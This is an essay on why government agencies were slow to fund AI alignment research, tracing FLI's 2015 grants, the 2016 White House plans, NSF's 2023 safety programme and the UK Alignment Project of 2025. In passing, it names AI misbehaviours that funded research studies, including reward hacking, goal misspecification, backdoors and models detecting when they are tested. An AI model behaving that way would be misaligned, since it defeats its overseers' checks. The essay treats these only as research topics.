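*AI Safety orgs should apply for government grants* is also pessimistic about government grantmaking, but it reaches the opposite conclusion from Habryka. It predicts that officials will fund a lot of pointless or even harmful work if left to themselves, so it recommends that safety researchers apply early. The post attributes the field's past reluctance to the effort and delay of applying, and does not mention distrust of government.

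### The dispute over military money

The disagreement has continued, and some of it is now about the military. In early 2026 the forum post *AICRAFT* invited alignment researchers to join a small project funded by DARPA and run by the technology company AE Studio. Six researchers would each get a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea, and $1,000 for about four hours of their own time. Applying took less than ten minutes, so the usual complaint about paperwork was not relevant.

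One reader objected that militaries were the worst possible users of AI and that aligning their systems would help them build more dangerous ones. The reader compared the post to a petrochemical company recruiting at an environmental conference. A defender of the project answered that it was basic research, in the same category as NSF grants. Another argued that the military would build AI anyway, and that its systems would be less safe if alignment researchers refused to help.

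Unlike Habryka's objection, this one would apply even if DARPA left the researchers completely free. It is also no reason to refuse money from NSF or a European research council. Before 2023 it could have discouraged researchers from applying to programmes such as Assured Autonomy, but there is no record of how many potential applicants shared it.

Others in the field welcome the military's interest. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, another forum post from 2026, promotes a joint programme of DARPA, NSF and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, as a crucial step towards using alignment research in government and military systems. Several readers of *AICRAFT* had more practical questions about who would judge the proposals, who would own the results, and what it would take to get permission to publish them.

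## How receptive the agencies were

Distrust of government could have had little effect on the field's funding if the agencies would not have funded the work anyway. Premise 4 of the supply-side explanation is that they would have funded it had researchers asked. This could be false for several reasons. Officials or reviewers might have been hostile, rejecting the work because they thought it foolish. They might have been indifferent, with no objection to it but more interest in other things. They might have wanted to fund it but been constrained, for example by a narrow mission. Or they might have been willing to consider proposals but had no agreed problems or methods by which to judge them. The reason matters because more applications could have overcome indifference, but probably not hostility.

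### What three professors expected in 2014

In early 2014 the charity evaluator GiveWell, where Open Philanthropy began, asked three senior American computer scientists about the risks of AI. All three held posts that would have let them lead an NSF grant. GiveWell published summaries instead of transcripts, so the wording may not be the scientists' own.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University thought that funding agencies tended to be less interested in safety than in making AI more capable, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). He knew the agencies well, having helped build a computerised assistant in a large DARPA-funded project in the 2000s. He was describing indifference more than refusal. He also said that AI researchers accepted safety as a legitimate subject, and mentioned work on whether a machine could follow anything like Isaac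 Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

The military was willing to fund safety research that made a technology more useful. It had paid for some research on machines that act alone but consult a person about difficult decisions. Recognising which decisions are difficult is a safety problem, but the military wanted such machines so that one pilot could control several drones.

Dietterich thought it would be good to interest NSF in AI safety in the long run, ideally through its computer science and social science directorates together. He expected research grants to attract academics to the subject, but warned that their proposals might be hard to evaluate.

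In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell called the lack of a technical framework the key obstacle to research on AI risk. Until the field had one, he considered money from NSF or DARPA "conceivable but unlikely". He also said that some AI researchers associated the subject with science fiction and with people who lacked technical credentials, and that others took any talk of risk as an attack on their field.

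Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that advanced AI would probably not be a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and that computer viruses and privacy were more serious problems, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He still considered it sensible for researchers to give the risks of advanced AI a little thought. NSF draws its reviewers from professors like him. A reviewer with his views could have admired the mathematics in an alignment proposal but would have given it little credit for addressing an urgent danger.

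None of the three described a proposal that an agency had turned down. The professors were giving informed expectations to a possible donor, so any of them who wanted the work to happen had a reason to stress that government wouldn't pay for it. But later evidence points the same way. When Karnofsky's foundation reviewed the field in August 2015, it listed no government among the field's funders. That year, the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reported that Francesca Rossi, a professor at Padua and president of the main international AI conference, welcomed the first private grant programme because it "fills a gap" in funding internationally. Her remark was a compliment in a press announcement, but it suggests that European agencies weren't offering anything similar either.

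### The missing framework

Russell's remark suggests a third explanation, in which neither side refused. A reviewer of a proposal on robot grasping knows to ask how often existing methods drop the object and why the new one should do better. In 2014, a reviewer of a proposal on controlling a system more intelligent than people had no agreed definition of control, no standard test and few earlier results for comparison. Fair-minded reviewers could easily have given such a proposal different scores, and a programme officer with more good proposals than money would then have had a defensible reason to fund something else.

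If this is right, most researchers who applied in 2014 would have been turned down, so the shortage of applications did not keep funding low. But the agencies would have been holding alignment to the same standards as everything else. Only the researchers could have supplied the missing framework, and there were very few of them.

Russell also suggested how to get a full programme funded. About a dozen researchers would meet for a week or two. They would then need a few years to publish a framework and get some useful technical results. After that, they could ask DARPA or NSF to pay for the programme.

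The first part happened within a year. FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and published a list of research priorities with an open letter. Dietterich, Russell and the founders of DeepMind were among the signatories. FLI's call for proposals, as Karnofsky's foundation summarised it, divided the computer science into four problems:

- Verification: how to prove that a system has certain formal properties.
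- Validity: how to make sure that a system with those properties doesn't still behave in unwanted ways.
- Security: how to stop unauthorised people from manipulating it.
- Control: how people can keep meaningful control of it once it is running.

Verification and security were established subjects with their own conferences and reviewers. Validity was closer to alignment, because a system can meet its written specification and still do something its designers never wanted. The agenda connected validity to work that agencies already knew how to fund. But it also covered law, economics and education, and the foundation's staff called it "very broad, and open to multiple possible interpretations", so a reviewer would still have struggled to use it as a standard.

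*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues, was much narrower. It uses the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean, cover a mess to earn a reward for a tidy room, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. It might learn habits on a factory floor that are dangerous in an office. It also has to know which objects to throw away without constantly asking people. A doctoral student could build an experiment around any of these problems, and a reviewer could compare the results with existing work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

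The government took up this framework within four months. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, reprinted the problems at length in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and used them as its main account of what AI safety involved.

The framework was most useful to researchers who could test their ideas on a learning system. MIRI's work on the logical foundations of reasoning was still hard to judge, as Open Philanthropy's staff found that same year.

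### The 2016 workshop

In June 2016 the White House science office and Carnegie Mellon held a workshop on safety and control for AI. CPS-VO's *Invitation to attend White House / CMU Safe AI workshop* (2016), posted on a site for researchers who work on computer-controlled machinery, explains that they held it because many people who built AI systems thought ensuring safety and control was becoming more important to AI's adoption than further improving the technology.

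Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers from DARPA, IARPA, NSF and the National Security Council, along with Amodei, Dietterich, Mitchell and FLI's Richard Mallah. Alignment researchers therefore had access to officials who could fund them, at a meeting on a subject close to alignment.

Most talks were about the reliability of systems that companies and agencies would soon be using, such as driverless cars. Ed Felten, the White House official behind the workshop, thought a robot apocalypse unlikely, and a mention of superintelligence amused the audience. Several speakers worried that an accident would frighten the public and cut off funding for AI research. They were sincerely interested in safety, but partly as a way to protect the rest of the field.

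Jason Matheny, then the director of IARPA, said that AI systems needed verification, validation, security and control. He ended by inviting research proposals from anyone, for small early studies as well as large projects. One attendee who worried about long-term risk was surprised by how few people there took it seriously, but still thought it would not be hard to design research relevant to long-term safety that sceptical officials would fund. It is unclear whether any AI safety researchers tested this impression by submitting a proposal to Matheny.

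The workshop is good evidence that the agencies were not generally hostile to safety research. Officials dismissed one motive for it, the fear of superintelligence, but a proposal did not have to rely on that motive.

### What the heavy constraints might have been

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that government funders faced "heavy constraints", but he did not say which funders he meant or what the constraints were. Matheny is plausibly one of them, because he had worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining the government, according to the introduction to his talk to effective altruists (Matheny 2016).

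His agency's mission limited what he could do with that interest. IARPA chooses specific problems whose solutions would serve the intelligence services, then recruits universities and companies to work on them, as Eaves (2017) explains in an interview with him. Even a sympathetic director could not pay a mathematician to think about the goals of future machines unless someone showed how the work would help intelligence analysts.

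Matheny's public language fitted this role. At an event in March 2018 he said that IARPA worried much less about "Terminator" scenarios than about "digital 'Flubber' scenarios", according to Nextgov's *This is Why the IARPA Director Doesn't Worry About Self-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He was comparing badly engineered AI to Flubber, a bouncing blob in a film that causes chaos without meaning to. The comparison fits a system that pursues a carelessly written objective well. The following year IARPA opened TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors, which is the kind of research that could serve both the intelligence services and AI safety.

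NSF had no such mission, but its officers depended on outside reviewers. In early 2016 Karnofsky's staff asked to speak with 35 AI researchers and tried particularly hard to find sceptics. By the time he wrote, they had held 25 of these conversations, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question but seemed broadly supportive once they heard the foundation's views.

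This sample was probably friendlier to alignment than the field as a whole, because a few prominent researchers declined to talk, and the staff suspected they were highly sceptical. Those who did talk may also have been polite because the foundation might fund them. Still, the sample suggests that a typical NSF reviewer in 2016 had no firm opinion about alignment and would have judged a proposal mostly on its technical content.

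Money was a weaker constraint. The federal government spent about $1.1bn on unclassified AI research in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council. The publicly funded part of NSF's eventual safety programme, about $7.5m a year, would have been 0.7% of that. Unless Congress provided more, an agency would have had to take that money from other work, so the obstacle was how much priority officials gave safety.

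### What the White House concluded

The Council's report of October 2016 includes a direct judgement on the risk from superintelligence. The committee thought that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument had three steps:

1. Most experts in the private sector believed that general AI, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away.
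2. The government should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the long-term fears were justified.
3. The best preparation was therefore to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks that already existed, and also to pay for research on more advanced AI and on ways to handle the problems it might bring.

The first step was less certain than the committee suggested. In its covering letter, the National Science and Technology Council said machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. That is hard to reconcile with a survey cited in the same document, in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. The committee described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain and evidently gave more weight to other experts.

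The second step matters more for funding, because it implies that long-term safety needs no separate programme. It is partly right. Researchers can study reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing the intended task, in quite simple systems. Amodei argued at the workshop that work on current systems was also the best way to start on the long-term problems. But some alignment problems barely arise until systems become very capable. For example, researchers cannot learn much about supervising a machine whose work they cannot check by studying one whose work is easy to check. A government that funded only research on existing failures would reach such problems late.

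The third step allowed for this, since it included research on managing the challenges of more capable AI, but the recommendations largely left that part out. Recommendation 13 was for the government to prioritise "basic and long-term AI research", and it did not mention safety. Recommendation 19, on turning AI safety into a mature branch of engineering, was addressed to AI and safety professionals and their societies, not to the agencies. The government's response to the long-term risk was mainly to watch for signs of it. Another recommendation was for a federal subcommittee to watch for milestones in AI progress, and President Obama similarly said in an interview at the time that it would be prudent to have benchmarks that showed general AI approaching.

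### What researchers asked for in 2016

The committee did not reach these conclusions for want of requests. The White House had invited public comments and received 161 responses. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces extracts from several that asked for safety research:

- Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that public funding could help researchers work out early how to build systems that learn what their users want.
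- The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society, wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering and money for research in it.
- Bostrom, for the Future of Humanity Institute, listed four topics on which work could start immediately: overseeing systems when feedback is scarce, making sure they don't resist interruption, preventing reward hacking, and inferring people's preferences from imperfect behaviour.
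- FLI asked for more funding for its own research agenda, MIRI's and that of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- MIRI advised against broad regulation and recommended encouraging technical research on safety and control.

These submissions count against the supply-side explanation that researchers didn't press government for a programme. In 2016 several of the field's main organisations asked for public support, including MIRI, whose leaders were among the most doubtful about government. But they sent their requests to the White House, which does not write NSF's funding calls. Responding to a general consultation also puts much less pressure on government than meeting repeatedly with programme officers.

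MIRI called the resulting report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI reasonable, so it is hard to argue that the field gave up on public money in 2016 because officials had rebuffed it.

Other respondents urged the government to ignore the long-term risk. The US Chamber of Commerce said fears of rogue AI came from misunderstanding the technology. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction and school debating clubs. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, thought superintelligence was decades away and might never come.

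AAAI's submission is the most useful guide to how reviewers might have behaved. The society wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also asked for safety research and observed that nobody yet knew how to build moral values into machines. An applicant who began with human extinction would probably have annoyed many of its members, while a proposal to stop a robot from gaming its reward would have matched the society's request. Researchers with concrete experiments in mind might have needed to write a new introduction but change little of the research itself.

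### Whether the plans became funding calls

The *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* appeared alongside the White House report and went much further on alignment. It came from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, and Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote it. One of its seven strategies is devoted to the safety and security of AI. The dangers it lists include "goal misspecification", in which the goals people program into a system differ from the goals they intended, and this is close to the standard definition of the alignment problem.

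NITRD wrote in the plan that "additional investments are needed" and ended the strategy with a paragraph on long-term safety and value alignment. It considered systems that might one day rewrite their own software, and called for research on systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals, ways to confine a system while people evaluate it, methods for inferring what users value, and values that provably survive self-modification. This list was close to what MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute might have written. NITRD also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and FLI's research priorities in support of the new investment.

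This interest outlasted the Obama administration. When the government asked for comments on the plan in 2018, AAAI (2018) called it a significant document. The White House's *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), issued under President Trump, kept the safety strategy and its passage on value alignment. When the Biden administration consulted the public in March 2022, GCRI (2022), an institute that studies global catastrophes, quoted the government's statement that building ethics and value alignment into AI "remains an open research area". The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) found the 2019 strategies still broadly valid.

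Alignment was thus an official research priority for more than six years before NSF opened a programme. The 2016 plan gave agencies no money, and each agency decided how far to follow it. The table shows which federal programmes ran before 2023 in each of the five areas the plan listed for more investment.

| Area in the 2016 plan | Dedicated programme before 2023 |
|---|---|
| Explainability and transparency | DARPA's Explainable AI |
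| Trust | Partly DARPA's Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy |
| Verification and validation | DARPA's Assured Autonomy |
| Security against attacks | DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI |
| Long-term safety and value alignment | None known |

Defence and intelligence agencies did issue calls on topics in the plan when they could use the results. They may have had the same ideas without the plan, so the table does not show that the plan caused these calls. It does show that the lack of a programme was specific to long-term safety and alignment. General grants supported some work on inferring what people want, especially in robotics, but no agency issued a call for it.

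NSF could have shown interest in alignment without a new budget by publishing a "Dear Colleague Letter", an open letter that can invite proposals on a subject and direct applicants to existing programmes. The Federation of American Scientists recommended that NSF publish one on specific problems in trustworthy AI, and that reviewers of every AI grant consider whether the project would make AI more trustworthy. NSF is not known to have published such a letter on alignment before 2023. That is better evidence of indifference than the lack of a programme, because a shortage of money or expert reviewers would not have prevented NSF from writing a letter.

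### Accepted and rejected proposals

The best test of the agencies' attitudes would be how they responded to actual proposals, but the record mostly shows the successful ones. They include the robotics grants behind the Berkeley and Texas papers, the $280,000 that Russell had received from DARPA by 2016, and NSF's award for the 2022 workshop on provably safe AI. These awards show that the agencies did not generally refuse to fund people who worked on alignment, and NSF clearly knew it was funding safety work when it paid for the workshop.

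There seems to be no detailed public account of an alignment proposal that NSF rejected before 2023. It is tempting to conclude that nobody applied, but an invented example shows how little the silence proves. Suppose researchers sent NSF ten alignment proposals, and one in 20 of the disappointed applicants wrote about it publicly. At NSF's usual success rate of 22%, about eight proposals would fail, and the chance that nobody wrote about any of them is

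0.95⁸ = 66%.

If NSF had been so hostile that it rejected all ten, the chance of silence would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which is almost as high as if the agency had been fair.

Russell's application for an Expeditions grant would be an especially useful case, because he was eminent, eligible and already running a centre on the subject, but the reviewers' opinions of it are not public. Without them, even a rejection would have revealed little, since NSF makes only a few of these awards and turns down many strong applicants.

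### Why a dedicated programme took until 2023

The lack of a framework is a good explanation for low funding before 2016 but a weaker one for later years. Russell had allowed a few years for publishing a framework and getting results. If that period began with FLI's priorities in 2015 or *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, an agency might have been ready to open a programme between about 2018 and 2020. DARPA and IARPA opened programmes on related problems during those years, so reviewers could evidently judge at least some safety research by then.

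The small number of academics in the field may explain part of the remaining delay. A programme officer who proposes a new call for proposals has to persuade colleagues that enough good applicants will respond. Even in 2022, an officer looking for an established community would have found only a few laboratories, and would have had to trust that people from robotics or software verification would also apply.

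The White House published its report three months before the Obama administration left office, so the officials who had organised the workshop had little time to turn its ideas into programmes. Their successors kept the text on alignment, which took less effort than defending a new budget line. The experts officials consulted had also told them that general AI was decades away, which made it easy to put the subject off.

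NSF seems to have been mostly indifferent to alignment between 2016 and 2022. Its staff had an official plan that named alignment, a usable list of problems and a large AI budget, but they gave other subjects priority. IARPA and DARPA are better described as constrained, because even an interested official there had to find a military or intelligence use for the work. The evidence of hostility mainly shows objections to talk of superintelligence, and much of it comes from professional societies, business groups and think tanks outside the agencies.

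Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for some applicants than for others. After 2016, a professor proposing a concrete experiment on reward hacking or learning from people probably had about the same chance of NSF funding as other computer scientists. Before 2015, she would have had to present the work as robotics or verification. A theorist studying how hypothetical superintelligent agents would reason would have struggled to get funding throughout the period.

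It is harder to say whether an agency would have created a programme if researchers had pressed for one. Their requests in 2016 led only to a paragraph in a plan, so a single round was not enough. A coordinated approach to NSF itself might have worked better, as Dori-Hacohen believed it had for disinformation, but there is little sign that alignment researchers tried this before 2022.

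## What happened when money for AI safety was offered to academics

No agency opened an alignment programme before 2023, so nobody knows how many proposals one would have drawn. Three other funding calls give some idea: a private competition in 2015, NSF's first safety programme in 2023, and a British-led fund in 2025. These calls should have drawn many good proposals if the field lacked money, but few if it lacked researchers able and willing to do the work.

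### The 2015 competition

In January 2015, after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk promised the institute $10m for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI set aside about $6m for an open call for grant proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), these were the first grants explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety.

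Max Tegmark (2015), an MIT professor who led FLI, reported in *AI grant results* on 30 March that the institute had received about 300 applications asking for about $100m. He had not known what to expect from such an unusual topic at short notice, and the response surprised the organisers. Most of the applicants must have come from outside the small existing field.

Expert reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter, or about 75 teams, to send full proposals by 17 May. On 1 July Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, announced 37 winning teams, who would share about $7m over three years. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the money and Musk the rest. The success rate by number was

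37 ÷ 300 = 12%,

and by value it was

$7m ÷ $100m = 7%.

The share of requested money that was awarded is lower than the share of applications funded because the average award was $189,000, while the average request was $333,000. NSF's computer science directorate funded 21% to 25% of its proposals in those years, so FLI's applicants were about half as likely to be funded as NSF's.

It is harder to say how many of the proposals were strong, but the number was probably closer to 37 than to 300, at least on the terms FLI offered. Open Philanthropy's staff read many of the applications with Dario Amodei, then one of their technical advisers, and were impressed overall. But Open Philanthropy also found "significantly fewer very strong proposals" in the first round than FLI's poll of its reviewers had implied. It chose to give enough for FLI to fund every proposal the panel considered among the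 strongest, so any further money would have gone to proposals the panel rated lower.

The reviewers did not always agree on which proposals were strong. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Amodei argued for 11 proposals that would probably have failed in the first round. Ten of them went through and four eventually won grants, so one reviewer's support may have decided four of the 37 awards. Reviewers on an NSF panel in 2015 would probably have had the same difficulty agreeing on which proposals were strong.

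### Small grants and withdrawn proposals

Some teams that Open Philanthropy considered strong, from leading institutions, withdrew between the two rounds. Its staff did not get to ask why, but suspected that the grants were too small to justify the effort of applying. The full proposals were long, and FLI advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. The staff had raised this concern with FLI after talking to other applicants who had considered withdrawing but stayed in. They thought the withdrawals might partly explain why deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, was under-represented among the winners.

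The grants were small by academic standards. Many of the projects lasted three years and cost about $60,000 a year on average, less than Open Philanthropy said it would expect a single graduate student to cost. FLI also capped overhead at 15%, and some applicants were unsure whether they had to negotiate this with their universities.

If the cap applied to direct costs, a grant of $60,000 a year left about $52,000 for research. A funder that paid overhead at the illustrative federal rate of 55% would have spent about $81,000 on the same research. The university therefore received about $21,000 a year less for each such grant than it would have at the federal rate.

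NSF's average research grant was more than three times as large, at $198,000 a year in 2021. A deep learning professor who could win one for her usual research had little financial reason to write a long proposal for FLI's money. The withdrawals suggest that for professors like her, safety grants competed with grants for other subjects. A federal programme offering grants of the usual size might have kept some of the teams that withdrew.

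### Whether the winners needed the money

FLI's call covered far more than alignment. One winner studied how to keep the economic effects of AI beneficial, and another studied human control of weapons. Oxford and Cambridge won money for a joint policy centre. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon worked on systems that explain their decisions, and Dietterich worked on systems that detect anomalies. At least four of the 37 projects were about alignment in the strict sense. Three were on how AI systems could learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and the fourth, by Benja Fallenstein at MIRI, was on how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

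If the same share of all applicants proposed such work, about 32 of the 300 applications were for alignment research. This estimate is rough because the reviewers may have favoured or disfavoured the subject. Thirty-two applications would still be a good response from a field of one or two dozen people, and that figure indicates interest in alignment much better than the total of 300.

MIRI submitted two proposals to FLI. This counts against the idea that MIRI's staff were unwilling to submit their work to an expert panel, although FLI was a friendly private funder and did not require them to accept government involvement.

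A large response can also come from people who would have done the work anyway. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought some grant winners would probably have found other funding, but doubted that most would. Two years later it sorted many of the projects into groups, but it had not examined them in depth and had low confidence in these judgements.

| Group | Grants | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
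|---|---|---|
| Most useful for growing the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | At least some were somewhat likely to have happened anyway |
| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have done similar work anyway |
| The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable |

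If the groups do not overlap, they cover 29 of the 37 grants. The nine promising projects in the second row are the best evidence that a lack of money was the obstacle. Up to 14 others, the policy projects and those within effective altruism, might have gone ahead without the grants. Some of these projects were very small. Grace (2015) reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* that a grant of $49,310 and another $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

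With only the original funding, about eight of the 37 projects would not have received grants. By their first annual reports, six of these eight seemed to be going fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected. So the competition had attracted more worthwhile projects than Musk's $6m could fund.

By the time of the 2017 review, the grantees had reported 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that were about safety in name only and continued work the researchers would have done anyway. Larks raised a similar concern about NSF in 2022. FLI's applicants had a good reason to describe their work as safety research, so the number of applications overstates how many wanted to change what they worked on.

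### From the competition to government money

Government could have continued what FLI started by funding the winners or issuing similar calls. No published study seems to follow all 37 teams into later federal awards, but Russell's case is well documented. He won an FLI grant for research on learning human values and still sought public money for related work, including the large NSF grant he applied for in 2016 and funding for the 2022 workshop.

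Russell also influenced what NSF asked for. Open Philanthropy understood that Hector Munoz-Avila, a programme director at NSF, had contacted him partly because of FLI's open letter. Russell then argued that an NSF call for proposals should include language like that in FLI's call. The NSF call was a Dear Colleague Letter on intelligent systems that monitor and assess themselves, within Robust Intelligence, one of NSF's general AI programmes.

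That letter is a partial exception to NSF's apparent indifference. It was about systems that notice when they are failing, a narrower subject than alignment but one useful for safety, and an NSF official had asked an alignment researcher for advice. Without figures for the proposals that followed, it is impossible to tell whether alignment researchers took the opportunity.

The episode also makes the field's failure to press NSF harder look more consequential. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics such as Russell might have more influence over calls for proposals from NSF and DARPA than it had expected. It thought DARPA's Explainable AI programme might also be related to the interest around FLI's competition, though it had no specific evidence of this. If one professor could change the wording of a call, several might have obtained a larger call. However, Russell was unusually eminent,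 and adding language to a call within an existing programme is much easier than getting money for a new programme.

### NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF opened its first dedicated safety programme on 27 February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. *USD20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the forum post that announced the call to alignment researchers, reports that the programme followed a year of negotiation, so NSF was discussing the idea by about early 2022, well before the chatbot's release. The post calls Open Philanthropy's support essential, and the foundation paid $5m of the planned $20m. NSF put up the other $15m, so it was clearly willing to fund safety research, but it may not have acted without Open Philanthropy.

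NSF offered $10m in each of two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and expected to make about nine awards per round. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5m over four. NSF did not cap overhead. At the illustrative 55% rate, an $800,000 grant would leave about $172,000 a year for research, more than three times what a typical FLI grant left.

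Parts of the call were close to alignment. The failures it listed for researchers to prevent included a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is the alignment problem. It also invited methods for inspecting a trained model's internal logic to find behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. It excluded work on security against attackers and work that made systems safer only by making them more accurate.

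But every applicant had to define safety precisely for a whole system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and show how to test it. The larger projects also had to include an experiment on a real system that learns. These requirements suited engineers who worked on robots or control systems, but a theorist who thought nobody could yet define safety for a highly capable AI would have struggled to meet them.

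The first round produced 11 awards worth $10.9m, two more than planned, so NSF evidently received enough proposals that it considered good. NSF published the universities and topics, which show what kind of work won:

- Eight projects concerned robots, vehicles, power systems, or methods for systems that learn by trial and error. For example, a team at Princeton planned a supervisor that would watch a robot and step in when necessary, and one at the University of Virginia planned to create rare but realistic road situations to find faults in driving software.
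- Two projects concerned generative AI. Researchers at Harvard sought mathematical assurances that such systems would not stray from their intended behaviour, in the near and the long term. A team from UCLA and the University of Illinois wanted to check and enforce safety constraints on what models generate, partly to align them with human values.
- One project, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, concerned how a system can detect data unlike anything in its training.

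By topic, two of the 11 were close to alignment and the Wisconsin project was on the border. NSF's list does not name the investigators, so an established alignment researcher could be working on one of the others. But Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* that both University of Pennsylvania awards involved members of a robotics laboratory. Most of the money seems to have gone to academics from neighbouring fields, as both Larks and Dori-Hacohen had expected of an NSF programme.

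NSF does not appear to have published the number of proposals. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the programme, told Federal News Network that it had received "what appear to be some really fantastic proposals", without giving a number. The 11 awards would imply about 48 proposals at the computer science directorate's usual success rate of 23%, or about 90 at FLI's rate of 12%. Either would be a respectable response from American universities and non-profits, since each investigator could take part in only one proposal per deadline.

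The second round shifted at least partly towards the models that most concern alignment researchers. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois won an $800,000 award to monitor, improve and certify foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots (Adams 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). NSF has since archived the call, which had no third deadline.

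### The Alignment Project

A much more direct test came on 30 July 2025, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opened its Alignment Project. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1m for research on alignment and on keeping AI systems under control, and applicants had six weeks to apply.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. This averages fewer than two applications per institution, so interest extended beyond a few large laboratories. There were nearly three times as many applications as technical safety researchers on McAleese's list for 2022. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%.

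The call was easier to answer than a federal one in several ways. Universities, companies, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest instead of a full proposal. Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, who was not on the panel that judged it. Almost 60% of the shortlisted teams won funding.

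Sceptics of public funding had worried that too few academics knew what alignment research needed, and this process dealt with that problem. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's official listing, invited researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". The sponsors could tell newcomers what would be useful before the panel made its decision. NSF's ordinary procedure offers much less of this help, although applicants can talk to a programme officer.

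The payment terms suited small organisations less well. The institute normally paid grants monthly in arrears, once the team had reported on its progress, so a non-profit needed enough cash to pay salaries until the money arrived.

The winners include safety researchers and newcomers. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, won support for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) announced funding for three principal investigators to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. The grant pays for five researchers for two years.

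Other winners brought methods from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer a model away from unwanted solutions. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) lists game theory, statistics and physics among the fields behind the four Canadian projects. These examples show that alignment money can attract established academics from other subjects, but they don't show the proportion of newcomers among the 60.

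Only part of the money was public. The total reached £27m, including £5.6m from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft, several charities and the Canadian and Australian governments also supported the fund.

In February 2026 the government promised a second round for that summer, but it did not keep to this plan. By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Given the response to the first round, a lack of good applicants is unlikely to explain the change.

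### What application counts can prove

The UK AI Security Institute had also received more than 300 applications for 20 earlier grants for research on the safety of AI across society. More than 150 outside reviewers helped choose among the applications.

| Call | Applications | Awards | Success rate | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, 2015 | About 300 | 37 | 12% | $189,000 |
| NSF, first round, 2023 | Not published | 11 | Unknown | $991,000 |
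| Earlier British safety grants | Over 300 | 20 | Under 7% | Not stated |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | Over 800 | 60 | Under 8% | About £450,000 |

Low success rates mean that applicants wanted more money than the funders had. They are little evidence of quality, because a funder with a small budget rejects good proposals along with bad ones. FLI and the Alignment Project both used a short first stage, which also attracts people who would not write a full proposal. The teams they shortlisted, about 75 and 101 respectively, are therefore a more cautious measure of serious interest than the total numbers of applications. NSF asked for a 15-page project description from the start, so its count of proposals would have been especially useful, but that count is missing.

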